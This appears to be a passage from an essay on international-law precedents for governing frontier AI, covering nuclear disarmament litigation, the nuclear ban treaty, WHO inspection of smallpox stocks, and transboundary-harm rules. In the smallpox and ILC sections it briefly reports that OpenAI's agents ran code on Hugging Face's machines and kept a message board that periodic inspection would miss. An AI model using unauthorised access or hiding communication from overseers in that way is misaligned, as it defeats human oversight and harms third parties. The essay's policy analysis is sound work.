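In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, filed suits at the International Court of Justice accusing all nine nuclear-armed states of failing in their duty to negotiate disarmament. It asked the Court to order them to start within a year, and did not ask for compensation. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general authority, and the other six did not consent to be sued.

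In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The vote was 9 to 7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases and 8 to 8 in the British one, where the president again cast the deciding vote. The majority held that a dispute exists only if the defendant knew, or could not have been unaware, that the other state positively opposed its position. The Marshall Islands relied on a speech it had given two months before suing, in which it said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. It gave the speech at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Delegations from 146 states attended, according to the chair's summary in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), but Britain did not. The judges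 also found the speech too general, because it did not identify what any particular state had done wrong.

Judge Gros had raised a similar objection in the French case, that Australia had protested for years without calling the tests unlawful. A government that might one day sue over frontier AI can easily avoid this problem by first writing to the other government and naming the duty and the conduct that breaches it. It would be harder to stop the other government from limiting the Court's authority over it, as Britain did in February 2017, when it excluded disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear states also take part. France had made a similar exclusion before its first Pacific test. Later in 2017 an American appeals court rejected a parallel suit against the United States, holding that American judges could not enforce Article VI.

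### A ban that the nuclear states did not join

The Nayarit conference was the second of three that turned the discussion away from the balance between nuclear powers and towards what a detonation would do to people. The conferences led to negotiations at the United Nations and, in July 2017, to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Austria was one of the 122 states that voted for it, according to ICAN, the campaign coalition that won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part.

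The parties to the ban treaty may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another state's. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its arsenal, or before if it agrees to a plan with deadlines for destroying it. A state that has already disarmed must open talks on inspections within 180 days of joining and have an agreement in force within 18 months, according to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The drafters left the parties to decide later which international body would verify the destruction of arsenals.

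The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and now has 75 parties. It is a legally binding halt, but only for the states that join, and almost all of those had already promised under the NPT never to acquire the weapons. For them, it mainly adds bans on threatening to use the weapons, hosting them and helping others with banned activities. In a doctoral thesis on the treaty's legal effect, Evans begins by asking what it can contribute to disarmament when the legal system rests on consent and every state with the weapons has vigorously opposed it.

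### Security for whom

The treaty gives its parties a forum for making their case. In December 2023 they set up a consultation on their security concerns and asked Austria to coordinate it. Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who ran it, writes in *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the contributors included governments that had joined or signed the treaty, its scientific advisers, the Red Cross and ICAN. He presented the result, Austria's *Report of the coordinator for the consultative process on security concerns* (2025), to the parties in New York in March 2025.

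The parties to the nuclear ban treaty are defending their security in the ordinary sense. Supporters of deterrence often treat their opposition to nuclear weapons as a moral position held by states that have no serious security problem, or have allies to solve it. Austria argues that nuclear weapons fundamentally threaten every state, whether or not it has them, relies on an ally's, or takes any part in a nuclear war. On this view, the weapons that some states call essential to their security directly threaten the security of others. A government that works to remove this threat is protecting its own people, as realists say governments should.

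Austria (2025) made the complaint about consent most plainly in its speech to the same meeting. It said that if deterrence fails, the consequences would be catastrophic for all, "including on states not engaged in the nuclear gamble", and asked, "What kind of security are we talking about and security for whom?" Elsewhere Austria has described a security system that holds the whole world and future generations "hostage". The complaint matches the second and third premises of the reversed tiering argument, with warheads in place of models, and "hostage" is very close to what Maheshwari and Nyholm mean by domination.

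The rest of the report explains why the gamble is a bad one. *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre that hosted a discussion of the report, sets out the reasoning. Nobody can prove or disprove that deterrence was the main reason there was no great war after 1945. Deterrence depends on human psychology and on machines, so it is bound to fail eventually. The parties find that uncertainty unacceptable because of what a failure would do.

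"Bound to fail" is too strong. If the chance of failure each year is a constant $p$, the chance of getting through $T$ years without one is

$$(1-p)^T,$$

which does shrink towards zero. But $p$ need not be constant, and if it falls fast enough, deterrence may never fail. The record since 1945 doesn't help much either. At a 1% chance each year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting from Nagasaki to today without another nuclear attack, so the long peace is compatible with a yearly risk that most people would find intolerable, and equally with a very small one.

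### Nuclear winter

The claim that a nuclear war would devastate countries far from the fighting is based largely on research into nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and could block sunlight for years and shorten growing seasons around the world.

In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues put estimates of this soot into models of the climate, crops and fisheries. In the smallest war they considered, India and Pakistan use 100 bombs of about the size dropped on Hiroshima. The explosions kill 27 million people, and two years later about 255 million people worldwide have no food. In the largest, fought by the United States, Russia and their allies, the explosions kill 360 million and more than 5 billion go without food. For both counts of people without food, the researchers assumed that countries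 stop trading food and people do little to adapt. Australia and New Zealand are among the few places that could probably still feed themselves.

Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise so high. A team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, modelled the same war between India and Pakistan in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove. Researchers who expect more soot to rise replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated a district with too little to burn. A 2020 study at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that how high the soot rises does depend in large part on the amount of fuel on the ground.

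The ban treaty's parties follow this research through their own advisers, the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group, whose latest review is *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025). In 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war and report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia, three of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, voted against the resolution, even though it asked only for information, the mildest kind of oversight.

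### The reply that deterrence protects outsiders too

When the United Nations adopted the ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend to ever join it, arguing that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. According to the European Leadership Network (2026), nuclear states and their allies still regard deterrence as necessary for international security.

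The strongest reply to the treaty's supporters is that deterrence may also protect people in states without nuclear weapons. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, including millions who starved in Bengal and Java, whose colonial rulers had not consulted them about fighting it. If nuclear weapons have prevented another war on that scale, they have protected many people who would have had no say in it. The American promise to defend allies such as Japan and Germany also gives those allies a reason not to build nuclear weapons, so abolishing deterrence could increase the number of nuclear states. Nuclear deterrence might pass Hansson's test, under which a risk is acceptable if it is part of a social system that works to the exposed person's advantage.

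Whether it does depends heavily on the soot. Suppose that deterrence prevents one war as deadly as the Second World War every century. If an all-out nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, deterrence saves more lives than it costs, on average, only when the chance of such a war is below

$$\frac{70\ \text{million}}{5\ \text{billion}}=1.4\%$$

per century. If the sceptics are right and the toll is nearer the 360 million killed by the explosions, the limit is about 19%. A government could reasonably believe that the true risk lies between the two.

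Austria answers that nobody can be sure of the benefit of deterrence, while everyone knows that deterrence can fail. Supporters of the ban can also point to Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and was invaded by Russia, a nuclear power, in 2022. Fear of Russia's arsenal has helped keep other countries' armies out of that war, so here nuclear weapons have protected the attacker. Even a real benefit would only partly answer the complaint about consent, because the nuclear states would still decide how large the benefit is and how much risk it justifies.

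Oliver Meier of the European Leadership Network, who took part in the Vienna discussion, made a more practical criticism. The report calls deterrence "dangerous, misguided, unsustainable and unacceptable", and Meier doubted that governments which think in terms of strategic stability would want to talk on that basis. He suggested working on transparency, risk reduction, assurances to non-nuclear states and help for victims. Kmentt agreed that reducing risk was valuable but thought the nuclear states defined it far too narrowly, leaving out the risk that comes from deterrence itself. Both agreed that the best place for the argument was the NPT's review process.

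### The two review conferences of 2026

The NPT review in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text, for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a paragraph on Iran. The conference's president did not submit the final draft because he lacked the votes (Wan, *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, 2026). He asked instead for an agreement on improving the review procedure, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

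The draft they failed to adopt would have given the non-nuclear states very little. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states had forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently, along with milder requests for more transparency and accountability. According to Sethi and Samudra (2026), a paragraph on nuclear sharing, in which allies host or help deliver another state's weapons, was reduced to a mention of "existing and evolving" arrangements and then deleted. Less than two months before the conference, France had announced that it would extend its nuclear cooperation to eight European partners.

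Even supporters of the NPT now leave disarmament out of their plans for it. Mattelaer (2026), in a study partly funded by NATO's international staff, calls the treaty regime a norm worth defending and proposes a minimal agenda of limiting proliferation, civilian nuclear energy, transparency, risk reduction and open dialogue. The non-nuclear states' strongest threat would be to leave the treaty, but the threat is hard to believe because more nuclear states would increase the danger they complain about. States excluded from frontier AI development would be in a weaker position, because most could not build frontier models and so would gain little leverage by promising not to. If they accept a tiered regime for AI, the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 is a reason to insist on an expiry date.

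The ban treaty's first review conference met from 30 November to 4 December 2026, also in New York. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), and called on all other states to join. They also agreed on a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations offering help. They put off creating a trust fund, so the help depends on voluntary offers.

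All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The 75 parties, 26 signatories and 46 observers still made up about three-quarters of the UN's members, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Some earlier observers were allies of nuclear states, and Austria took their presence as a sign that they were willing to engage.

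### What the demand changed

The ban treaty has given its parties a legal norm against the weapons and a regular forum in which the states exposed to the danger set the agenda. The forum's last two presidents came from Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet arsenal it inherited, and South Africa, which built its own bombs and then dismantled them. But as far as anyone can tell, no nuclear-armed state has cut its arsenal because of the treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China is expanding its arsenal, and France has announced that it will expand its own.

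Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, thinks the treaty has had some influence on how the nuclear powers treat victims. In the days around the conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France widened its compensation law. Parke said both governments knew the issue was central to the meeting. The timing suggests a link, but Polynesian campaigners had been pressing France for decades, and neither measure affects either country's nuclear arsenal.

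The parties at the conference also warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risk of nuclear use. They called on the nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, a much smaller demand than abolition. The nuclear states could accept this without giving up anything. It will be hard to tell whether the conference had any effect on them, because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

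## International oversight of the last smallpox stocks

The United States and Russia hold the only authorised stocks of live variola, the virus that causes smallpox and could kill millions. Like the other seven nuclear-armed states, they stayed away from the nuclear ban treaty's conference, but they have long let outsiders inspect their smallpox stocks. The World Health Organization (WHO) must approve their experiments on the virus, and its inspectors visit both laboratories. In the 1990s, nearly every government that gave an opinion wanted the virus destroyed, but both countries still have it.

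### How the virus came to two laboratories

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A year later, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. By then, laboratories were the only known places the disease could return from.

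The World Health Assembly is WHO's governing body, and every member state has one vote in it. In 1980 it declared smallpox eradicated and asked that only a few sites keep the virus. By the mid-1980s governments had either destroyed their known stocks or sent them to two centres. The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The Russian stock is now at VECTOR, a Siberian institute that was once part of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

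Some countries had handed over samples that the two centres were storing, which gave them a claim that states excluded from frontier AI development lack. Thailand told the Assembly in 2011 that the stocks belonged to WHO, not to the United States or Russia.

### How the oversight works

A scientist at either centre who wants to use live virus needs WHO's permission. An advisory committee, set up in 1999 with members from every WHO region, assesses the proposal, and WHO's staff then approve or refuse it. In 2018 the committee assessed ten projects on tests, vaccines and drugs, and the staff approved them all, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, and nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make live virus from DNA. These rules are formally recommendations, which governments are supposed to write into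 their own laws.

Every two years, a team of independent experts is meant to spend about a week at each centre. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that they usually arrive after the laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for maintenance, so that they can enter areas that are hard to reach during live work. They check 16 aspects of how the laboratory manages biological risk, and WHO publishes their report with sensitive details removed. *WHA agrees on “major review” of smallpox virus research* (Lim, 2007) reports that Thailand wanted the reports published in full, but the United States worried about them falling into the wrong hands, and WHO's staff sided with the United States. The account was published by the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia that wanted the virus destroyed.

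The Assembly receives a yearly report and can change the rules, as it did in 2007. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the advisory committee had recommended letting the two centres insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to help test possible drugs. Many governments objected, prominently African ones, and the Assembly's resolution excluded genetic engineering of the virus from all approved research. States without the virus had stopped work that the United States had proposed, which is close to a veto over research.

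But this oversight had limits. Lim reports that Sandia, an American government laboratory, had begun inserting synthetic smallpox genes into other organisms and maintained that WHO's rules did not cover synthetic copies. In *Dealing with the possibility of stalemate*, also written for the Third World Network, Hammond (2011) complained that the committee's members included American and Russian government scientists linked to the research they were judging. The 2007 resolution ordered a review of the membership for conflicts of interest and geographical balance.

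### The deadline that kept moving

In 1986 a WHO committee first recommended destroying the virus, and another later proposed the end of 1993 as the deadline. Some scientists objected, and that deadline passed without the virus being destroyed, as did a second in June 1995. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a new deadline of 30 June 1999. The decision was unanimous, according to The Irish Times' *Health group sets date for destruction of smallpox virus*.

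But the resolution required the Assembly to decide again before anyone destroyed the stocks. In 1998 WHO asked its 191 members for their views, and 79 replied. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) reports that 74 favoured destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided. WHO's expert committee was much more divided. Five of its nine members wanted the virus destroyed on time, two wanted it destroyed eventually, with a review in five years, and two wanted to keep it.

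In May 1999 the Assembly let the United States and Russia keep their stocks for research until 2002 at the latest. Keeping the virus beyond 2002 would now require a new decision, whereas previously destroying it had required one. The two countries got that decision in May 2002, a few months after the anthrax letters in the United States had made biological terrorism a pressing fear, when the Assembly authorised a "further, temporary, retention". The text, in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), postpones the choice of an end date until the research allows a consensus on timing.

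From then on, delay favoured the two holders. As Hammond pointed out, if the Assembly decided nothing, the old authorisation stood and the holders did not have to destroy their stocks. Because the Assembly works by consensus, they could prevent a new destruction date by disagreeing. Even a vote might not have led to destruction, since the Assembly has no power to enforce it, according to Texas Tech University's *Smallpox Decision at the 64th World Health Assembly*.

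Forty-six African countries asked for the remaining smallpox virus to be destroyed by June 2010, but the United States offered only a "major review", according to CIDRAP News' *WHO defers decision destroying smallpox virus*. The Third World Network said the review, held in 2010, had found no compelling reason to keep the virus. CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011) describes a milder conclusion, that researchers and regulators should find new ways to test drugs and vaccines so that the virus could be destroyed.

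At the 2011 Assembly, the United States, Russia and their co-sponsors proposed keeping the virus and reviewing the question in five years. Iran, speaking for 22 countries, called for a fixed date for destruction, saying "enough is enough". China, now an AI power, was then among the states asking others to give up the virus, and it also wanted a clear timeline. Lim (2011), also writing for the Third World Network, reports in *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* that several sources said Washington had lobbied governments as high as heads of state. Iran insisted that any vote be by secret ballot, which would have made such pressure less effective.

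The vote never took place, and Iran might well have lost it. In Lim's account, roughly 60 governments, including the whole European Union, favored keeping the virus for the time being, and roughly 30 favored destroying it or setting a date to do so. Ethiopia, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo had joined the American side. The 1998 survey and the 2011 speeches are not strictly comparable, but the countries holding the virus seem to have persuaded many governments as well as outlasted them. The Assembly put the question off for three more years.

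The Assembly again discussed destroying the virus in 2016 and 2019 but set no date. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus, on the unanimous advice of its committee, and it plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Some campaigners, such as the People's Health Movement, still want the virus destroyed.

### The case for keeping it

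The holders argue that their research protects everyone. Smallpox could return from a forgotten or hidden stock, or from a laboratory that builds the virus from its published genome. The laboratory route became much more credible in 2016, when researchers told WHO's committee that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. Most living people have no immunity to smallpox, and testing a drug or diagnostic on the real virus gives more confidence than testing it on a relative.

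Research on the live virus helped produce tecovirimat, the first treatment for smallpox, which the American drug regulator approved in 2018. It has also helped with mpox, a milder related disease that caused 124,753 confirmed cases in 128 countries between 2022 and 2024, according to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025). The Assembly's members accepted that the research had benefited public health in the mpox emergencies. This helps explain why African governments, whose citizens were most exposed to mpox, became less insistent on destroying the stocks.

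Research on live variola has narrower benefits than the general argument for it suggests. Smallpox vaccines come from vaccinia, a different and much less dangerous virus, and in 2018 most of WHO's committee saw no need for live variola in vaccine development beyond studies already approved. Members were split over whether diagnostics required it. The strongest remaining reason to use it was to develop drugs, particularly a second one that worked differently from tecovirimat. American regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021, yet in 2024 the committee recommended more work on additional drugs. Trials reported in 2024 also found that tecovirimat did not heal mpox sores faster than a placebo. The research programme has no end date, so its supporters can nearly always find a reason to continue it.

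Synthesis weakens the arguments both for and against destroying the stocks. If a skilled laboratory can rebuild the virus, destruction removes less of the danger, but it is also less final than Russia claimed in 2011, when it called destruction irreversible.

The argument that everyone benefits also depends on who would get the vaccine. In 2019 WHO held 2.8 million doses in Switzerland, and France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States had pledged another 27 million. Together these would cover about 0.4% of the world's people, and they made up about 5% of the 600 to 700 million doses then thought to exist. WHO's advisers thought this might be adequate, because only patients' contacts, health workers and others at special risk would be vaccinated. If an outbreak spread further, a country without its own supply would depend on other countries to share theirs. Smallpox research does better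 than frontier AI on Hansson's test, but it passes only if the vaccine reaches the people exposed to the risk.

### Vials in Maryland and an explosion in Siberia

In 2011 the United States argued for keeping the virus partly because undisclosed stocks might exist elsewhere. Zimbabwe replied that nobody had documented any. In 2014 an undisclosed stock turned up in a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland. It contained 16 old vials labelled as variola or suspected of containing it. Six held virus that could still infect people, including one strain scientists had not seen before.

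WHO's inspectors could not have found the vials, because their mandate covers only Atlanta and Koltsovo, but they could make sure that the vials did not become a third stock. American officials moved the vials to the Atlanta centre for testing and then destroyed them in front of WHO biosafety staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses. South Africa had destroyed its cloned fragments of smallpox DNA in the same way earlier that year.

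The other accident was at VECTOR, where a gas cylinder exploded during repairs on 16 September 2019, blowing out windows and badly burning a worker. Russian officials said that nobody had been handling dangerous organisms in that part of the building. WHO is supposed to inspect the site every two years. Its inspectors had left seven months before the explosion and, according to WHO's own list, did not inspect the site again until October 2023. The pandemic probably explains some of the gap, since the Atlanta inspection due in 2021 was also late, but inspectors returned to Atlanta in May 2022, 17 months before they returned to VECTOR. WHO had no right to send a team without Russia's consent.

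Inspectors can rank the problems they find by urgency, ask for a plan to fix them and publish most of what they saw, but they cannot close a laboratory, seize a sample or impose a fine.

In 2025 the United States began leaving WHO. Experts quoted in *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) feared that outside oversight of the Atlanta stock would end and that other countries would suspect a secret weapons programme. The withdrawal was complete on 22 January 2026, but three months later the CDC let WHO's inspectors in. WHO (2026) reported that the laboratory still met international standards and had no problems that needed immediate correction, though it asked for a follow-up plan. The visit suggests that the government saw no good reason to end an established practice, which is reassuring but gives nobody a right to another inspection. Unless the United States rejoins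 WHO, it will have no vote on the future of the virus at the 2029 review, though it will still hold its stock.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI lacks

Oversight was possible partly because there was so little to oversee. *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'* (Cooper, 1996) reported that about 400 samples remained. They were kept in freezers at two sites. Inspectors could also find large data centres, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours. A rule like the 20% limit on the genome would not be easy to enforce on files that anyone can already download.

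The virus also stays the same between inspections, while AI models change. An inspector who visited OpenAI every second year, when the laboratory had stopped work for maintenance, would have missed the agents' message board. Inspectors of a frontier developer would have to watch its work continuously, as METR's staff have begun to do at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

The United States and Russia gave up little income by submitting their smallpox stocks to supervision, because nobody sells the virus, although vaccine and drug companies earn money from governments that fear the disease. The leading AI companies sell their frontier models, and their governments expect military and economic power from them. WHO's staff had to remove from their reports only what a terrorist could use, whereas an AI inspector would also learn information that a competitor would pay for.

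The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, long before they agreed to inspections, and no government wanted the disease back. By contrast, states disagree about whether superintelligence would be a disaster or a prize, and those that most want to build it first have the least reason to invite supervision.

The condition most likely to carry over to AI is that two rivals each held something dangerous. American officials have a reason to admit inspectors to Atlanta that has little to do with WHO or its 193 remaining members. If they refused, Russia could close VECTOR to inspectors, and nobody outside Russia would know what was happening there. The United States and China could come to accept inspectors for the same reason, if each worried enough about accidents in the other's AI laboratories to open its own.

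## What international law gives states exposed to danger from abroad

WHO can inspect the smallpox laboratories in the United States and Russia because both countries allow it. A state that fears a dam, a reactor or an AI training run in another country usually has no such arrangement and must rely on the general rules that bind all states, which judges and diplomats developed in disputes over rivers, factory smoke and power stations. Under these rules, a government must assess the dangers of activities it permits and warn and consult the states exposed to them, but it still decides whether the activities go ahead.

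### Lake Lanoux

Lake Lanoux lies on the French side of the Pyrenees and drains into the Carol, a river that some 18,000 Spanish farmers relied on. In the 1950s France planned a hydroelectric scheme that would divert about a quarter of the Carol's flow and return the same amount of water before the river reached them. Spain argued that an 1866 border treaty and general international law forbade France to begin without Spanish agreement. The two governments sent the question to five arbitrators.

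In *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957), the tribunal reasoned that if France needed Spain's prior agreement and the two states could not agree, France would have to give up the scheme. Spain would then hold a "right of veto" over French territory, which it could use arbitrarily. The tribunal knew of a few arrangements of this kind, including territories that two states govern jointly, but would accept another only on clear and convincing evidence, which it did not find. The drafters of a 1923 convention on hydroelectric power had also started by making prior agreement compulsory, but they dropped the requirement.

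France still had to consult Spain in good faith and consider every Spanish interest that the works might affect, including interests that were not legal rights. It also had to satisfy those interests as far as its own plans allowed. A state that broke off talks for no reason, delayed abnormally or systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals would be breaking the law. France won the case but still concluded an *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* about the lake.

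The stakes in the Pyrenees were small, and the arbitrators noted that Spain had not clearly claimed the works carried an abnormal risk. That leaves a little room to argue that an abnormally dangerous project needs the neighbours' consent. No international court seems to have accepted this argument, and the lawyers who later drafted rules for disastrous risks rejected it.

### The 2001 articles

Those lawyers sat on the International Law Commission, which the UN General Assembly elects to clarify and develop international law. In 2001 the Commission finished a set of articles on lawful activities that risk significant harm across a border. The articles define such a risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so probability and magnitude count together (International Law Commission, 2001). The superforecasters put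 the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%, but with 8 billion people alive that amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, far more than any reactor accident could cause.

In the earlier example of Kenya and the training run in Texas, if the articles bound the United States and applied to AI, the federal government would have to make the company get permission before starting the run. It would also have to review projects already under way and any major change to them.

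Before giving permission, officials would need an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. The company could write it, but the government would have to designate a public or private authority to evaluate it, and would be responsible for the conclusions.

If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm, the United States would have to notify Kenya and send it the technical information and analysis behind the finding. The United States could not decide on the permit until Kenya had replied or six months had passed. Six months is a long wait in an industry where downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about three months.

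Either government could then demand consultations on how to prevent the harm. According to the Commission, they should weigh how great the risk is, whether anyone could repair the damage (no one could after extinction), how much the project matters to the host state, what prevention would cost, and whether the exposed state would help to pay. They should also consider the standards that the exposed state applies at home, so a government that lets its own companies train models unchecked would have a weaker case.

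If the talks failed, the United States could go ahead. It would have to take Kenya's interests into account, but it would decide how. The Commission explained that any other rule would give the affected state a veto, and cited the Lake Lanoux arbitration.

Kenya's strongest procedural right would apply if Washington never notified it. Kenya could then request notification, giving documented reasons. Published safety tests might be enough, but a vague fear would not. If Washington refused, it would have to explain why in writing and consult Kenya on request. During those talks, Kenya could ask the United States to take feasible measures against the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the run for a reasonable period. This is the closest the articles come to a halt, and the word "appropriate" leaves the United States plenty of room to refuse.

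Once the run was under way, both governments would have to keep exchanging information about its risks, and the United States would have to report any emergency without delay. OpenAI took eight days to go public after its agents had run code on Hugging Face's machines. The United States would also have to inform the people at risk, including foreigners, and find out their views.

The state where a frontier laboratory operates could withhold anything vital to its national security, as well as industrial secrets and intellectual property, which covers much of what an inspector of the laboratory would want to see. The International Law Commission intended this exception to be narrow, and expected a state that uses it to describe at least the risk and the kind of harm in general terms. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report would probably fall within the exception.

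If the two governments still disagreed after six months, either could insist on a fact-finding commission. Neither could block it by refusing to nominate a member, because the UN secretary-general would then appoint a single investigator. The governments would have to consider the findings in good faith but would not have to follow them.

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the Commission's work on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only "took note" of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them in 2015, and none has followed. Their authority comes from courts that find the same duties in customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina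 and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that could seriously harm a neighbour. New Zealand had asked the court to apply such a rule to France in 1995.

### Hinkley Point C

The Espoo Convention of 1991, a separate treaty that most European states have joined, is the best test of how these duties work for a very unlikely disaster. A party that plans a project on the convention's list, which includes nuclear reactors, must notify any other party likely to suffer significant harm from it.

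In March 2013 Britain approved two large reactors at Hinkley Point in Somerset, about 250 kilometres from the Irish coast. It did not notify Ireland or any other state under the convention, reasoning that a severe accident was so improbable that the plant was not likely to cause significant harm abroad. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the decision in the English courts and lost. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that "likely" meant a real risk, not a bare possibility.

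Friends of the Irish Environment and a member of the German parliament took the matter to the convention's Implementation Committee, a group of experts that reviews whether parties comply. In 2016 the committee found that Britain had broken the convention. The committee had long held that a state has a duty to notify unless it can rule out serious harm, however unlikely, and Britain could not rule out such harm from a major accident at a nuclear plant.

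The English judges had asked how probable the accident was, whereas the committee asked whether it could be ruled out. On the committee's reading, a low probability estimate does not excuse a state from telling its neighbours about a dangerous project. This fits the Commission's wording, which covers a low probability of disastrous harm. The weakness of the committee's reading is that almost no harm can be ruled out entirely, so it would cover every factory without the word "significant" and a list of dangerous activities to limit it.

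The committee could not cancel the permit. It recommended that Britain ask the other parties whether notification would still be useful. Britain wrote to them in December 2016, more than three years after the decision, including to countries that had wanted a say before it was made. In March 2017 the committee asked Britain to consider holding off on construction until the other parties had replied. Construction continued, and the plant is still being built.

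No frontier developer could meet the committee's test, since none can rule out a catastrophe from the systems it hopes to build. But the Espoo Convention's list of activities does not include training AI models. The United States signed the convention in 1991 but never ratified it, and China is not a party. An AI power therefore has no duty under the convention to notify anyone about AI training. The International Law Commission left such a list out of its own articles, partly because it expected technology to soon make one out of date.

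### The climate opinion

A class of law students in the Pacific islands began the campaign for the International Court of Justice's climate opinion in 2019. Vanuatu took it up, 132 states co-sponsored the request, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus in March 2023. On 23 July 2025 the judges unanimously rejected the largest emitters' argument that the climate treaties contained all the relevant duties and left each government free to decide how much to cut. The reasoning in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) rests partly on customary law, and much of it could therefore apply to other dangers.

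A state must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment beyond its borders, which means it must use all the means at its disposal but does not have to succeed. Judges have held that the standard rises with the probability of the harm and with its seriousness. A government must pass laws, enforce them against private companies and actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger. Rich states with strong institutions have to do more than poor ones.

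The same duty includes precaution. The Court borrowed the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's statement that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". States therefore cannot use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay, though the judges were referring to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

The Court also explained that a state can break this duty before anyone is hurt. Jutta Brunnée, a Canadian law professor, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that this clarifies the earlier cases, some of which seemed to require damage first. This matters a great deal to a state that complains about the risk of losing control of AI, because the harm might leave no one alive to compensate.

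The Court also held that a state owes this duty to all other states, because everyone has an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. Brunnée notes that the Court had never before said this about environmental harm beyond national borders. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand claimed that every state had a right to be free of atmospheric nuclear tests, but the Court never ruled on the claim. Any state can now complain, but one that has not been harmed can ask only that the offender stop the breach, promise not to repeat it, and compensate the victims.

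A state that breaches international law must end the breach, which may mean repealing the laws or permits that amount to it. If the breach caused damage, the state must repair the damage, pay for it or formally acknowledge the wrong. To get compensation, a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the loss.

The opinion is not binding, and the judges did not name any state as a wrongdoer. Its practical effect depends on whether courts and governments rely on it. The United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, is still bound by the customary duties. The Court said that a state outside the treaties that does not cooperate as their parties do must prove that its policies are adequate, but no court can compel the United States to do so.

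### A duty to regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, makes the fullest case that existing international law already requires states to act on AI. They wrote it before the climate opinion. They accept that the probability of human extinction from AI is unknown but not zero. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty cannot justify doing nothing about irreversible harm. They base the duty to act on human rights law, which requires states to take reasonable steps against threats to life. They conclude that every state where AI is developed must regulate it to reduce the risk of extinction, and they found no existing law that did so. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk and bans some, and a 2024 Council of Europe convention requires AI to respect human rights,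 but neither addresses extinction directly.

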